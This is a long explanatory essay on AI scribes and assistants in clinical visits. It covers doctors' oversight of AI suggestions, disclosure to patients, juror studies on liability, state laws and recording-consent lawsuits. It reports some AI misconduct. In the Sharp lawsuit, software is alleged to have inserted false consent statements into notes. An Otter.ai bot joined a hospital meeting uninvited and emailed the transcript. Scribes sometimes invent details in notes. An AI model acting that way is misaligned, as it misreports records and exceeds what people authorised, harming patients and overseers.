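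A doctor who notices a doubtful suggestion still needs a reason to reject it. Sometimes the reason is obvious, as when the assistant recommends tablets for a patient who can't stop vomiting. Often the doctor has only a vague unease, while the assistant offers a fluent explanation. Sources can give the doctor better grounds, but in the dermatology study they also made wrong answers more convincing. Sánchez adds that an AI's explanations may not reflect how it produced its output, and so may increase trust without helping doctors tell correct output from incorrect. In the Kenyan trial, experts thought clinicians' responses to red alerts were justified in just over a quarter of cases.

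A doctor may be liable for a misdiagnosis after following an assistant's wrong recommendation, or for ignoring available information after rejecting a correct one. According to Sánchez, cases in which AI may have played a part have begun to reach NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's health service. If the software logs every dismissed prompt, a doctor who overrules it also leaves a record that could be used as evidence in a lawsuit.

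Employers can add to the pressure. Penda Health got its clinicians to resolve more red alerts partly by showing them how they ranked against their colleagues. This may well have improved care, since most of the alerts were sound. But ranking clinicians also gives them a reason to comply with the unsound ones.

All four conditions have to hold at once. Even if each held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold only about 66% of the time.

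The doctor's control still has some value. The dermatologists who had started with the right answer kept it in about 65% of the cases where the AI was wrong. Control works best for errors that a doctor can recognise and correct in seconds, such as a wrong dose in a draft, and worst for a plausible diagnosis suggested mid-conversation or a question the assistant never raised.

The medical ethicist Daniel Sokol, whose advice Sánchez endorses, says doctors should be able to justify accepting or rejecting a recommendation with reasons other than that the AI made it, and should write those reasons down. This would force doctors to find a reason and would help protect them in court, but it would also take time they may not have.

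Without such a record, a hospital can't easily tell whether its doctors are exercising control. Sánchez warns that people can satisfy a rule requiring human oversight by countersigning a recommendation without examining it. Counting how often doctors overrule the assistant doesn't show whether they are examining its advice, because a rate near zero could mean that the advice is excellent or that nobody is checking it.

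## Should the client be told what the AI suggested?

When only the doctor sees the software's suggestion, nobody else can catch a mistake in it. A patient who is told about it could check it against what she knows of her own history.

Telling a patient about AI can mean three different things. Suppose a woman complains of tiredness and the assistant suggests testing her thyroid. Her doctor could tell her:

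- that an AI is **present** and listening
- what it **suggested**, in this case the thyroid test
- whether the suggestion **changed the decision**, for example because the doctor hadn't thought of her thyroid

### What patients usually hear

Consent wording usually covers only the AI's presence. KFF Health News reports that a doctor might ask whether the patient minds an AI scribe helping to take notes, and that practices commonly accept a spoken yes. CTRC's *Ambient Listening AI Scribe Consent Guide* (2026), written for Californian clinics, recommends explaining the tool in plain language and recording the patient's answer in the chart. Its proposed chart entry mentions an "AI scribe" but not any suggestions the AI makes.

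That wording is accurate for software that only drafts notes. Baum (2026), in *Patient perspective on AI scribes*, concludes that patients accept scribes when doctors handle the conversation well. But a patient who accepts help with notes may not know that the same product can also prompt her doctor. If a hospital turns on a feature that displays conditions the doctor hasn't documented yet, and its doctors still ask patients the same question, her consent seems to cover that feature too.

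### Why a patient might want to know

Doctors generally have to explain the reasonable options and their risks before treating someone. If the assistant suggests a reasonable option, the patient should hear about it, just as they should if the doctor read about it in a journal. Informed choice is therefore a stronger reason to disclose the option than to disclose that the assistant suggested it.

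Telling a patient that advice came from the AI assistant matters more when she can correct it. Suppose the assistant advises against a painkiller because the patient's record lists a blood thinner. If the doctor says only that the painkiller is unsuitable, the patient will probably accept that. If the doctor adds that the assistant advised against it because of the blood thinner, the patient can reply that she stopped taking the blood thinner last year.

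Telling the client also matters when someone else stands to gain from the suggestion. A patient can allow for her insurer's interest in a cheaper scan only if she knows that the insurer prompted the doctor to suggest it. But the doctor may not know either, which weakens this argument. Doctors who saw the opioid alert that Purdue had paid for couldn't have warned their patients, because they didn't know about the payment.

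### Why a doctor might say nothing

Doctors don't usually tell patients when they have looked something up or asked a colleague in the corridor, and they take responsibility for their advice wherever the idea came from. The comparison works well for an AI assistant that answers when asked, since the doctor chooses the question and uses the answer much as she would use a textbook. It works less well for live suggestions because, unlike a textbook, the assistant listens to the patient, and the clinic can adjust it to bring up some subjects more than others.

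Telling patients everything would also take too long. Suppose an assistant makes six suggestions per visit and the doctor spends 20 seconds explaining each one. A doctor with 20 patients would spend 40 minutes a day on this, more than twice the documentation time that scribes saved in the study of five American health systems. Patients would also have to work out which one of the six suggestions mattered.

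Finally, patients may trust their doctors less, though experiments suggest the effect is small. In a 2024 study in *Nature Medicine*, Moritz Reis and colleagues showed 2,280 people identical medical advice and varied only its supposed source. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when they believed an AI had been involved, even alongside a doctor. In a 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open*, Reis and colleagues showed 1,276 American adults advertisements for fictional family doctors. Participants rated doctors who mentioned using AI as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic, even if the doctors used it only for paperwork.

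In a 2025 survey of 1,455 people, Joanna Cavalier and colleagues at Duke University tested separately how people rated replies drafted by AI and how they reacted to being told that AI had written them. Respondents preferred the AI-drafted replies to those written by humans by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Telling them that AI had written a reply lowered their satisfaction by about 0.1 points.

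These people judged imaginary doctors and messages, and patients may react differently to a doctor they have known for years. The experiments also tested only a bare label, not a doctor who says what the software suggested and why it does or doesn't make sense. That explanation might reassure patients more than the label alone. Even if trust does fall, that is a poor reason for secrecy, because a patient who would mind knowing has a stake in the matter and will probably mind more if she finds out later.

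### One followed, one rejected, one with a sponsor

How much the doctor should say depends on what the suggestion was and what became of it.

If the doctor was already about to order a thyroid test, mentioning that the software suggested it adds little. If the suggestion changed the plan, one sentence is enough to say that the software suggested the test and the doctor agrees because the patient is tired and always cold. The patient might then say that another clinic tested her thyroid last month. The case for mentioning the software is stronger when the stakes are higher, so a suggestion that leads to surgery deserves more explanation than one that leads to a blood test.

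Most rejected suggestions aren't worth mentioning. A patient doesn't need to hear that the assistant recommended a vaccination she had yesterday. But some suggestions contain information that the patient is entitled to, whatever its source. The woman whose doctor forgot to arrange a second scan of the spot on her lung should hear about the spot. For other rejected suggestions, doctors could ask whether they would have to tell the patient if a competent colleague had raised the same point.

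That test depends on the doctor's honesty. A doctor who dismisses the reminder out of embarrassment is unlikely to mention it, so a duty to disclose fails when the patient needs it most. A record that the patient or an independent reviewer can check would protect her better.

An AI's suggestion is no longer comparable to a colleague's when a payer or advertiser has an interest in it. If a prompt to discuss stable kidney disease appears only because the diagnosis raises a payment, the patient needs to know about that interest, whether or not the doctor followed the prompt. The doctor can't investigate each prompt during a visit, so the hospital would have to publish who pays for prompts and what they are meant to increase, and the screen would have to label sponsored prompts. The doctor could then tell the patient about the sponsor when such a prompt affects the visit.

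Disclosure isn't always enough. A patient who learns that her insurer prefers one of two adequate scans can ask about the other. She can do much less if she learns that a drug maker paid for an alert about her pain, because she can't tell what an unsponsored alert would have recommended. A hospital should refuse such an alert rather than just disclose who paid for it.

### How mock jurors judge a doctor who overruled the AI

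Telling a patient about a rejected AI suggestion also gives the patient something to use in a lawsuit against the doctor. Several experiments suggest this is a reasonable worry.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors. In the case they considered, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or a sign of lung disease, and the patient's side was suing. The researchers varied what the jurors read about an AI that had examined the same image. *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, by AZmed, which sells such software, gives some of the exact figures.

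| What jurors read about the AI | Share who sided against the radiologist over the brain bleed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | over 56% |
| It also missed the bleed | 50.0% |
| It also missed the bleed, with a figure for how often its all-clears are wrong | about 33% |
| It found the bleed | 72.9% |
| It found the bleed, but half of its alarms are false | 48.8% |

In the lung case, 78.7% held the radiologist liable when the AI had found the problem and 63.5% when it had also missed it.

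The AI's alarm was correct in the scenario that hurt the radiologist most, and real trials would tend to involve the same kind of case. Patients sue when something has gone wrong, so courts will rarely hear about suggestions that doctors were right to reject. Telling jurors the AI's error rate partly corrects for this, because they learn how often the doctor had seen false alarms, but a hospital can provide that rate only if it has measured it.

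Whether a doctor forms a view before seeing the AI's result may also affect how jurors judge her. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports on a follow-up study, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, with 282 mock jurors. The AI had again flagged a bleed that the radiologist didn't see. Nearly 75% of jurors found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it once before seeing the AI's result. A doctor in a consultation could show the same independence by writing down a provisional diagnosis before looking at the assistant's list. This may be impossible with live suggestions, because they can appear while the patient is still describing her symptoms.

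Both studies used images that contained an abnormality. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) tested a choice of treatment instead. A fictional doctor gave a woman with ovarian cancer either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a nonstandard one, and the treatment harmed her. The hospital's AI had recommended either the dose the doctor chose or the other one. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The table gives the average ratings from 1,202 American adults.

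| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Doctors scored 0.42 points higher when the AI's advice matched the dose they gave, whichever dose that was. Giving the standard dose raised their score by only 0.29 points. Overruling the AI therefore counted against doctors even when they followed usual practice.

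Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The physicians' lowest average, 5.31, went to the doctor who gave the nonstandard dose against the AI's advice, so medical training evidently doesn't remove the effect.

Even the lowest American average was above the midpoint of 4, so participants leaned towards finding each decision defensible. In all three experiments, people read a short written case, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and deliberate together. The researchers also didn't test whether it helps the doctor to have told the patient about the suggestion at the time and explained the reasons for rejecting it. This would plausibly help, because the explanation would show that the doctor had considered the suggestion.

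The experiments also suggest harm to patients. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology studies, argues that doctors face pressure not to disagree with AI, because disagreeing and being wrong will count against them. Patients then go through extra tests and worry, and everyone pays for the tests.

### What the law requires

Texas has two laws on telling patients about AI. One of them, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, allows practitioners to use AI to recommend a diagnosis or treatment based on the patient's medical record, provided they act within their licence, comply with other laws and review every record the AI creates. They must also tell patients they use it, according to the Texas Academy of Family Physicians' *New Texas laws require health care providers to disclose AI use*. Penalties range from $5,000 to $250,000 per violation, according to the Texas Medical Association's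 *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws*.

The second law, Texas House Bill 149, is broader. It took effect on 1 January 2026. Except in an emergency, healthcare providers must give the patient a clear and conspicuous notice, in plain language, by the day the treatment or service begins.

Neither law requires the doctor to say what the AI suggested or whether it changed the decision. A general notice on the first day of treatment could come months before a suggestion that matters. It is also unclear how well the laws fit an assistant that listens. SB 1188 refers to recommendations based on the medical record, while a live suggestion may be based on something the patient just said. The Texas Medical Association describes House Bill 149 as applying when a patient "interacts with" an AI system, which may not include prompts that only her doctor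 can see.

Under California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, a clinic that uses generative AI to write to patients about their health must say so and explain how to reach a person. Messages that a licensed professional has read and reviewed are exempt. The law doesn't cover live suggestions, because they go to the doctor, who then speaks to the patient in person. The exemption also makes sense only if the review is careful, but a doctor who approves a message after a quick glance may send it without any notice.

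### The patient who asked for the recording

A patient who suspects that she wasn't told everything might ask to see what the assistant recorded. According to Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?*, an AI scribe was listening when Gail Renee Raphael, a patient in Washington State, met her primary care doctor for the last time, by telehealth in March 2026. Her attempt to obtain the recording led to a court case, *Raphael v. Mantei*.

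A trial judge in Clark County decided that she had no right to the audio, reasoning that it served an "administrative purpose" and was comparable to a doctor's handwritten notes. The American Medical Association describes the decision as one of the first of its kind in the country.

Comparing recordings to handwritten notes makes sense if the recording exists only to produce the note, which the patient can already see. A duty to hand over recordings might also lead clinics to delete them sooner. But a recording contains the patient's own words, not just what the doctor chose to write down. If the AI drops the word "not" from one of her answers, the recording may be her only way to prove the mistake.

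Other courts don't have to follow a trial court's decision, and the judge's reasoning may not extend to suggestions because this case concerned a recording. Federal privacy law gives patients access to records that providers use to make decisions about them. A recording used only to write a note is easier to call administrative than a suggestion that changed a diagnosis.

Patients can also record visits themselves, although the doctor has to agree in 11 states, including Washington, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Dear doctor* (2026). A recording would capture what the doctor said about the patient's treatment, but not an AI suggestion that the doctor read silently and dismissed.

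### What the hospital keeps

Ambient assistants leave behind more than a note. Epstein Becker Green's *Jim Flynn and Alaap Shah Quoted in Healthcare IT News* lists transcripts, prompts, confidence scores and alternative recommendations, and says health systems must decide which of these belong in the legal medical record. Flynn and Shah, lawyers who advise health systems, argue for keeping such material in a separate repository. That would keep the chart readable but make it harder for a patient to find out that a rejected suggestion exists.

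Many hospitals avoid this question by deleting consultation transcripts. IPCSG's *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025), a patient group's summary of a *New England Journal of Medicine* article, reports that most American institutions delete them once the note is final, mainly because they fear malpractice claims.

A patient who sues can probably get more of what a hospital keeps than one who only asks. In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant material from the other before trial, a process called **discovery**. *Always On*, from the malpractice insurer ProAssurance, warns that nearly all malpractice cases already include requests for digital communications and metadata, which shows who opened or changed a record and when. It adds that an ambient system may store the full audio, depending on its settings. A court can order a hospital to hand over this material even if it is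 stored in a separate repository, and the hospital can't lawfully keep deleting relevant material once it expects a lawsuit.

Deleting the recording can hurt the doctor as well as the patient. Shryock (2026), in *Your AI scribe is saving you time*, describes a hypothetical case from Sarah Matt, a practising physician. Two years after a visit, the AI's note turns up in a malpractice case and contains a detail that nobody discussed. The vendor may have gone out of business, but the doctor's signature is still on the note. A recording could have shown that the software made up the detail, though the doctor would still have to explain why they didn't catch it.

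According to Shryock, contracts usually limit the vendor's liability for errors in the notes, leaving the doctor or the practice liable. Lawyers increasingly regard a one-click statement that the doctor has reviewed the note as weak evidence of a real review. Metadata could weaken that evidence further by showing, for instance, that the doctor signed a two-page note four seconds after opening it.

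It is too early to know how courts will treat this evidence. Brady (2026), in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts*, found no public malpractice case tied to an AI scribe, although Bill Satterwhite, a physician and lawyer, cautioned that this doesn't mean there are none. Sánchez notes that in Britain, doctors' misuse of AI has already led to referrals to the General Medical Council, which regulates them. Sánchez also explains that the legal standard is unsettled because courts compare a doctor's conduct with customary practice, which doesn't yet include using AI, and failing to use it isn't yet considered negligent.

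A hospital's choice of what to delete could distort a malpractice case. Suppose the assistant warns of a possible blood clot in a patient's leg. The patient explains that a scan ruled one out that morning, and the doctor dismisses the warning. She later turns out to have a clot, and sues. If the hospital has deleted the audio but kept the log of prompts, and the doctor's note omits her explanation, the records will show that the doctor dismissed a correct warning but not why. Sokol advises doctors to record their reason for dismissing a warning, which would preserve her explanation without preserving the whole conversation. If the patient could read that reason, she could confirm or dispute it.

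## Who has to consent to being heard?

Gail Renee Raphael went to court to get the recording of her visit. Other patients have sued because they say they were recorded without being asked. Whether they have a valid legal claim depends partly on where the visit took place.

### One-party and all-party consent

Federal law and most American states require only **one-party consent**, so anyone taking part in a conversation may record it, or let someone else record it, without telling the others. A doctor in Ohio who agrees to her own AI scribe therefore needs no one else's consent under the recording law. Other states require **all-party consent**, which means everyone in a confidential conversation must agree first. In California, which has this rule, anyone a clinic records without consent can claim $5,000 per violation or three times their actual losses, whichever is greater.

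The Association of Health Care Journalists counted 11 states where a patient needs the doctor's agreement to record a visit, but other lists of states that require everyone's consent include as many as 16. The lists differ mainly because some states have mixed rules. Michigan's statute seems to require everyone's consent, but its courts have let people record conversations they take part in. Oregon generally requires everyone in a face-to-face conversation to know about the recording, but lets one participant record a phone call. Nevada's rules are roughly the reverse. So a clinic may need different consent for an office visit and a phone appointment with the same patient. If the doctor and patient are in different states, following the stricter rule is safest.

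HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, lets a hospital send patients' data to a company that works for it without asking the patients. But the law firm Alston & Bird warns hospitals that following HIPAA is not a complete defence, because state laws can impose their own consent requirements. California's medical confidentiality law, for example, specifies the font size of the authorisation.

### Does the company count as an eavesdropper?

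An AI scribe usually sends everyone's speech to the company that runs it. One can see that company as the doctor's tool, like a tape recorder, or as an outsider listening in.

Under one-party consent the difference seldom matters, because a participant may let an outsider listen. Federal law makes an exception when the recording is made to commit a crime or a civil wrong. Patients have tried to use this exception against clinics whose websites passed their data to technology companies, with mixed results. Bloomberg Law's *ZoomCare Defeats Privacy Class Suit Over Use of Google Analytics* (2026) reports that a judge dismissed one such claim because the patient hadn't alleged enough facts. Law360's *Veradigm Can't Shake Suit Over Patient Portal Data Tracking* reports that another judge let federal and state wiretap claims over similar tracking go ahead. Neither case involved a microphone in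 a consulting room, so they are only a rough guide to how courts would treat one.

In Michigan the company's status could decide a case, because the courts exempt people taking part in the conversation but may not exempt a company that a participant brings in. In California the company's status matters less to the hospital, which needs everyone's consent even if it makes the recording itself.

But California also has a separate ban on outsiders who read or listen to messages in transit, and federal judges have disagreed about how it applies to companies that record what visitors do on other firms' websites. In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), the judge compared the company to a tape recorder. In *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), another judge asked whether the company was capable of using what it recorded for its own purposes. By the second test, a scribe company that can train its models on the recordings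 looks more like an eavesdropper than one that can only return a note. (In a lawyer's office, the presence of an outsider can also threaten privilege.)

### The lawsuits against Sharp and Sutter

Jose Saucedo sued Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego health system, in late November 2025, according to *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use* in Becker's Hospital Review. He alleges that a clinic used Abridge to record his appointment that July without his consent, and that he found out only by reading his medical notes.

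In *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*, de Marco reports Saucedo's allegation that the software automatically added statements to the notes that patients "were advised" of the recording and "consented". He says that neither happened. If he is right, the notes contain fabricated evidence that would help the hospital in a dispute over consent. Sharp would also be unable to tell from its charts which patients had been asked for consent.

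A clinic could avoid this by leaving the consent line blank until a staff member fills it in. The doctor could also ask for consent, start the recording and have the patient repeat the answer, though that evidence lasts only until the audio is deleted. Saucedo says Sharp apologised and told him the file could stay on the company's servers for about a month. Patients who read their notes after that would have no recording to check them against.

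Saucedo estimates that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. At $5,000 each, that would come to $500 million. He also wants corrections to medical records and an order stopping Sharp from using the tool without proper consent. Sharp told reporters that safety and privacy were its top priorities and that it couldn't comment on the lawsuit, ArcaMax reports.

The second case is *Washington v. Sutter Health*, which three patients filed in federal court on 8 April 2026 against two Californian health systems, Sutter Health and MemorialCare. In *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), the patients' lawyers, Potter Handy, allege that both systems recorded visits with Abridge without clear notice or informed consent, and gained from this, partly by capturing more billable services. The claims rest on California's recording and medical confidentiality laws and on the federal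 wiretap law, among others. Under the confidentiality law, patients can claim $1,000 for a negligent release of their information without proving harm.

Alston & Bird point out that the patients allege the recording itself wronged them. If a court agrees, a hospital couldn't undo that wrong by handling the audio carefully afterwards. The patients have not sued Abridge, although the company's role is central to their argument. The patients want "clear" notice and "meaningful" choice but, according to Alston & Bird, don't define either.

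Neither case appears to have produced a ruling by early December 2026, so these remain allegations, and more have followed. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) describes a class action claiming that health-care providers' use of AI violates Pennsylvania's wiretapping law, which also requires all-party consent.

### Britain and the European Union

Under data-protection law in Britain and the EU, a clinic needs a lawful reason to use information about any identifiable person. Providing health care is one, so the clinic usually doesn't need consent under that law to use an AI scribe. It still has to tell patients what it collects and why, and collect no more than it needs. Patients can normally get a copy of a recording the clinic still holds, though Raphael could not get one.

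The scribe company may use the audio only on the clinic's instructions. If it uses recordings for its own products, it becomes legally responsible for that use and needs its own lawful reason. Other laws can still require consent. Germany, for example, makes it a crime to record someone's private speech without permission.

### What makes consent real

A patient can consent to an AI scribe without knowing what she has agreed to. Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025) studied this at NYU Langone, a New York health system, in *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*. They observed and interviewed 18 clinicians who were trying out a scribe, and surveyed 103 patients who had experienced one.

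After a brief description of the scribe, 84 of the 103 patients consented. After a longer one that covered the AI features, data storage and the company's involvement, only 57 did. The study can't show which of these details made people refuse. The patients were answering a survey, so refusing had no consequences, and most had been to college. But the result suggests that much of the consent clinics now get depends on patients knowing little about the scribe.

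Very few patients refuse in practice. Lawrence and colleagues cite a report from Kaiser Permanente in California, where clinics gave standard notice by a sign or a spoken explanation and fewer than 0.5% of patients refused, over more than 2.5 million uses. Perhaps patients mind less when their own doctor is asking and they can see the benefit. Or perhaps many didn't read the sign, or didn't feel able to object. "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" one of the New York doctors asked.

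Nearly all the patients wanted to know how the audio would be used, where it would go and who could hear it. Many of the doctors weren't sure how the data was stored or secured, so they couldn't have answered. One doctor had learned from the product team that the data could be kept for up to a year and that the team would study the transcripts to improve the technology, and wasn't comfortable with that. A hospital that leaves consent to its doctors should at least give them written answers to these questions.

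Consent to one function isn't consent to the others either. Of the 103 patients, 65 were comfortable with the software writing routine notes, 44 with it helping to plan treatment and 31 with it helping to diagnose. A clinic that adds live suggestions to its scribe should therefore ask patients for consent again.

It is less clear how often patients should be asked for consent. Kathiramalai, Davis and Schaller (2026) surveyed patients in the waiting room of an English fracture clinic for *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations*. Of the 54 who answered, 36 wanted to give consent at every visit or every use, six wanted to give it once for all future visits, and 12 preferred no AI at all. Only six said they understood ambient AI very well, so some might answer differently after using it. Nineteen respondents said a doctor's recommendation would make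 them more likely to agree, and six said it would make them less likely.

Asking for consent properly takes time, and one New York doctor called it a waste of time when every second of a visit counts. Lawrence and colleagues recommend giving patients information before the appointment, then briefly confirming consent in the room. This seems sensible, because patients can read the details without keeping the doctor waiting, and the doctor's question then takes ten seconds. Lawrence and colleagues also want patients to opt in, on a form separate from the general consent to treatment.

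### Refusing, and stopping halfway

One patient in New York wondered whether it was possible to opt out of the AI assistant or whether the office would always use it from now on. A clinic can respond by promising anyone who refuses the same doctor, the same appointment length and no extra charge, and by not asking for a reason. Patients who refuse may still be at some disadvantage, since a doctor who has to type will look at them less.

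Other patients agree to the scribe and then hold back. In the New York survey, 36 of the 103 patients said they would be likely to censor themselves about mental health, 42 about sexual health and 53 about illicit activity. Even a complete note of the conversation then leaves out what the patient withheld, and the doctor has no way of knowing that anything is missing.

Pausing the scribe can help if the doctor offers to do so before a sensitive subject comes up, for instance when the next questions are about drugs. A patient who has to ask for a pause has already revealed that there is something to hide. The doctor must then write up the unrecorded part by hand and remember to restart the scribe. A pause also doesn't remove what the patient has already said, so she needs a way to have the recording deleted. Lawrence and colleagues suggest letting patients agree to recording for some kinds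 of visit and not others, which would spare them from deciding in the middle of a difficult conversation.

### What else the recording is for

In the same survey, 61 patients didn't want their data to go to the scribe's vendor at all. Scribes normally send the audio to the vendor, so some of those who consented may not have realised this, or may have objected to what the vendor does with the data later.

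That later use is at issue in a lawsuit against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio. A mother alleges that Abridge used recordings of families' visits to improve its products, and that the hospital did not properly get parents' consent for this (Van Alstin, 2026, *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*). The hospital strongly disputes the allegations. Because Ohio requires only one party's consent to record a conversation, recording the visits probably didn't break its recording law, so the later use of the recordings may matter more than in the California cases.

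Companies have a fair argument for wanting data from consultations. AI scribes do worse when patients switch between languages, and training them on real conversations is the obvious way to fix that. If only the most trusting patients allow it, the software may keep failing the others. Removing names lowers the risk, and American privacy law allows wider use of data once identifying details are gone. But a voice or an unusual family story in a transcript can still identify a patient. Withdrawing consent later also helps little, because it is difficult to remove one person's influence from a trained model.

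Asking patients separately about other uses of the recording, with "no" as the default, would deal with most of this. They could then accept the scribe and refuse those uses. The vendor would have to keep the recordings of patients who refused out of its training data, and the hospital should be able to check that it does.

In the Raphael case, doctors' organisations compared the recording to dictation and called such material "merely temporary administrative tools", Henry reports in *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*. That description no longer fits if a company keeps the recording to develop its products, because the recording is then more than a temporary aid to writing the note.

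### Companions

A patient can consent for herself but not for the husband sitting next to her. In an all-party state, he also needs to consent if he joins the conversation. In a one-party state, the doctor's consent is enough to record him. Alston & Bird advise hospitals in every state to check whether spouses and caretakers clearly know about the recording.

The doctor is the natural person to request consent, and can ask everyone at once. If a companion says no, the AI scribe should stay off, because the patient usually needs the companion more than the doctor needs the scribe. Asking the companion to wait outside would penalize them for refusing. A daughter who joins by speakerphone is easy to forget, and she may be in a state with a stricter consent rule. Consent is harder still in couples and group therapy, because everyone present is a client.

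### Children and teenagers

Parents normally decide for young children, so the clinic has to ask them. In the Dayton case, the mother, whose two children had received care at the hospital that included mental health services, says nobody asked her. WHIO's *Dayton Children's Hospital faces lawsuit over AI recording tool* (2026) quotes the complaint's claim that the tool was "capturing, and preserving every word spoken in the room".

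A parent's permission works less well when the child talks about that parent, as when a boy describes the temper of the father who gave permission. Many states let teenagers consent to some care themselves, often including sexual health care, and doctors commonly see teenagers alone for part of the visit. A recording or detailed note of the time alone could reach the parents through the online record.

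A workable rule would be to get a parent's permission, explain the scribe to the child in simple words, and respect the child's clear objection. When a teenager is alone with the doctor, the scribe should be off unless the teenager wants it on. The doctor should be free to switch it off whenever a child may be in danger at home, even if a parent has agreed to its use.

### Interpreters

An interpreter speaks more than anyone else in the consultation, but it's unclear whether she is a party to the conversation or only relays it. In a state that requires every party's consent, a careful clinic would get hers. Many interpreters work by phone or video, so they can't see a phone on the desk and may be in another state.

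The interpreter also has reasons to care about being recorded, since an employer could use the recording of her mistakes to assess her. Agencies and hospitals could settle this in their contracts by telling interpreters which clinics use scribes and limiting how anyone may use the audio. The doctor should still mention the recording at the start of each visit.

The patient's consent also depends on the interpreter. If the interpreter shortens the explanation to "they use a computer for notes", the patient hasn't heard about the company or the recording. A written or recorded explanation in the patient's language would be safer. The scribe may also be of little use to patients who need an interpreter. One New York doctor said 75% of their patients spoke Spanish, which the product didn't support.

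### Trainees and people who walk in

In an intensive-care unit, doctors, nurses and therapists go from bed to bed together, discussing each patient. In *Clinician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes in the Intensive Care Unit*, Jalilian, Manafi and colleagues (2026) showed 52 intensive-care staff at UCLA an AI scribe and asked what they thought of using it there. None had yet used one on the unit, so their answers describe what they expected.

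Many liked the idea, but trainees worried about surveillance. One compared it to the panopticon, an imagined prison whose inmates never know when a guard is watching. Trainees learn partly by proposing wrong diagnoses and hearing why they are wrong, and they may suggest fewer diagnoses if a supervisor can replay what they said. A respiratory therapist didn't know whether the hospital would keep the audio, a transcript or only a summary.

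In a state that requires all-party consent, staff who take part in a confidential discussion would need to consent like anyone else. The senior doctor could ask at the start of the round, but trainees are unlikely to refuse the person who writes their evaluations. It would be better for the training programme to ask them privately at the start of a placement, and for the hospital to ban using recordings to assess staff.

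Specialists come and go during a round, and relatives may walk in halfway through. Anyone who arrives after the announcement hasn't agreed to be heard. Staff suggested a visible signal on the equipment, which would at least warn people, though a court might not treat staying in the room as consent.

Jalilian and colleagues recommend getting consent from every participating provider before starting. With a large team, this could often rule out using a scribe. If each of ten people independently agreed 95% of the time, all ten would agree for only about 60% of rounds. If the patient is unconscious, a relative or other legal representative would have to decide for them.

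It would be simpler to leave the scribe off during the discussion and turn it on at the end, while one doctor summarises aloud. This loses some of the detail that staff hoped to capture, particularly in long talks with families about how far treatment should go. But only the people present for the summary have to agree to it, and trainees can make mistakes in the discussion without being recorded.

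### The bot that joined hospital rounds

Sometimes a meeting is recorded even though nobody in it chose to record it. On 23 September 2024, the transcription tool Otter.ai joined and recorded an online meeting where doctors at an Ontario hospital were discussing patients with liver disease. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025) explains how this happened.

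A doctor who left a hospital in June 2023 remained on its meeting invitation list under his personal email address. More than a year later, he installed Otter.ai on his own device. Scassa's *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* explains that the tool can scan a user's calendar, join meetings, and share summaries and transcripts without being told to each time. The hospital's doctors discovered that it had recorded their meeting when it emailed them a summary and access to the transcript.

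The transcript included seven patients' names, diagnoses and treatment. The email went to a list of 65 people. Of these, 53 confirmed that they had deleted it or never received it, and the other 12 appeared to have left the hospital. The hospital told the former doctor to ask Otter.ai to delete the recording, but he didn't reply. Nearly three months after the meeting, the hospital wrote to five of the patients, as the other two had died.

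The commissioner's office told the hospital to ask Otter.ai directly for deletion, to check that departing staff lose access to calendars, and to hold people in a virtual lobby until the host admits them. A lobby would probably have stopped the bot if the host had looked at the names. In the United States, Otter.ai is being sued over claims that it trained its tool on users' conversations, and a complaint against another company, Granola, alleges that its bot joined video calls without the participants' knowledge (Ruehr, *10 Ways To Avoid Privacy Risks Revealed In AI Notetaker Suits*).

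The seven patients weren't at the meeting, so a rule requiring every participant's consent would have protected the doctors' words and only indirectly the patients' private information. Ontario's health privacy law protected the patients by making the hospital responsible for their information, no matter who is discussing it.

### Relatives who aren't there

When a patient mentions a brother's drinking during a visit, nobody present can consent for the brother. Potter Handy list family medical history among the information that Abridge's system captures.

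When a patient talks about a brother during a recorded consultation, American recording law does not require the brother's consent, because he isn't part of the conversation. HIPAA treats what the patient says about him as part of the patient's own record. Under British and European data-protection law, it is also the brother's personal data if he is identifiable. In principle the clinic should tell him it holds the information, unless this would take disproportionate effort or break professional secrecy.

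Asking the patient's brother for consent would do more harm than good. The doctor would have to reveal that the patient had come in and what they discussed, and patients might stop mentioning illnesses that run in the family. Doctors have always written down such histories without asking the relatives, but with an always-listening assistant, a company also receives the patient's exact words, which may include the brother's name, his job and a visit from the police.

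When a patient talks about her brother, limits on how the recording is used can protect him better than consent. The note should contain only what matters for the patient's care, such as "brother with alcohol dependence", without his name. The clinic should have the audio deleted soon after the doctor signs the note. The vendor shouldn't train on passages about relatives, even if the patient has agreed to training, because that information isn't only hers to share. If the brother is a patient at the same hospital, the assistant shouldn't link what she said to his record.

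## What is different in a lawyer's office?

If a recording of a meeting with a lawyer gets out, the client loses privacy, as a patient would if a medical visit were leaked, but may also lose the case, because the other side can use the recording as evidence. A legal rule called **privilege** protects against this by keeping certain confidential communications, such as those between lawyer and client, out of evidence.

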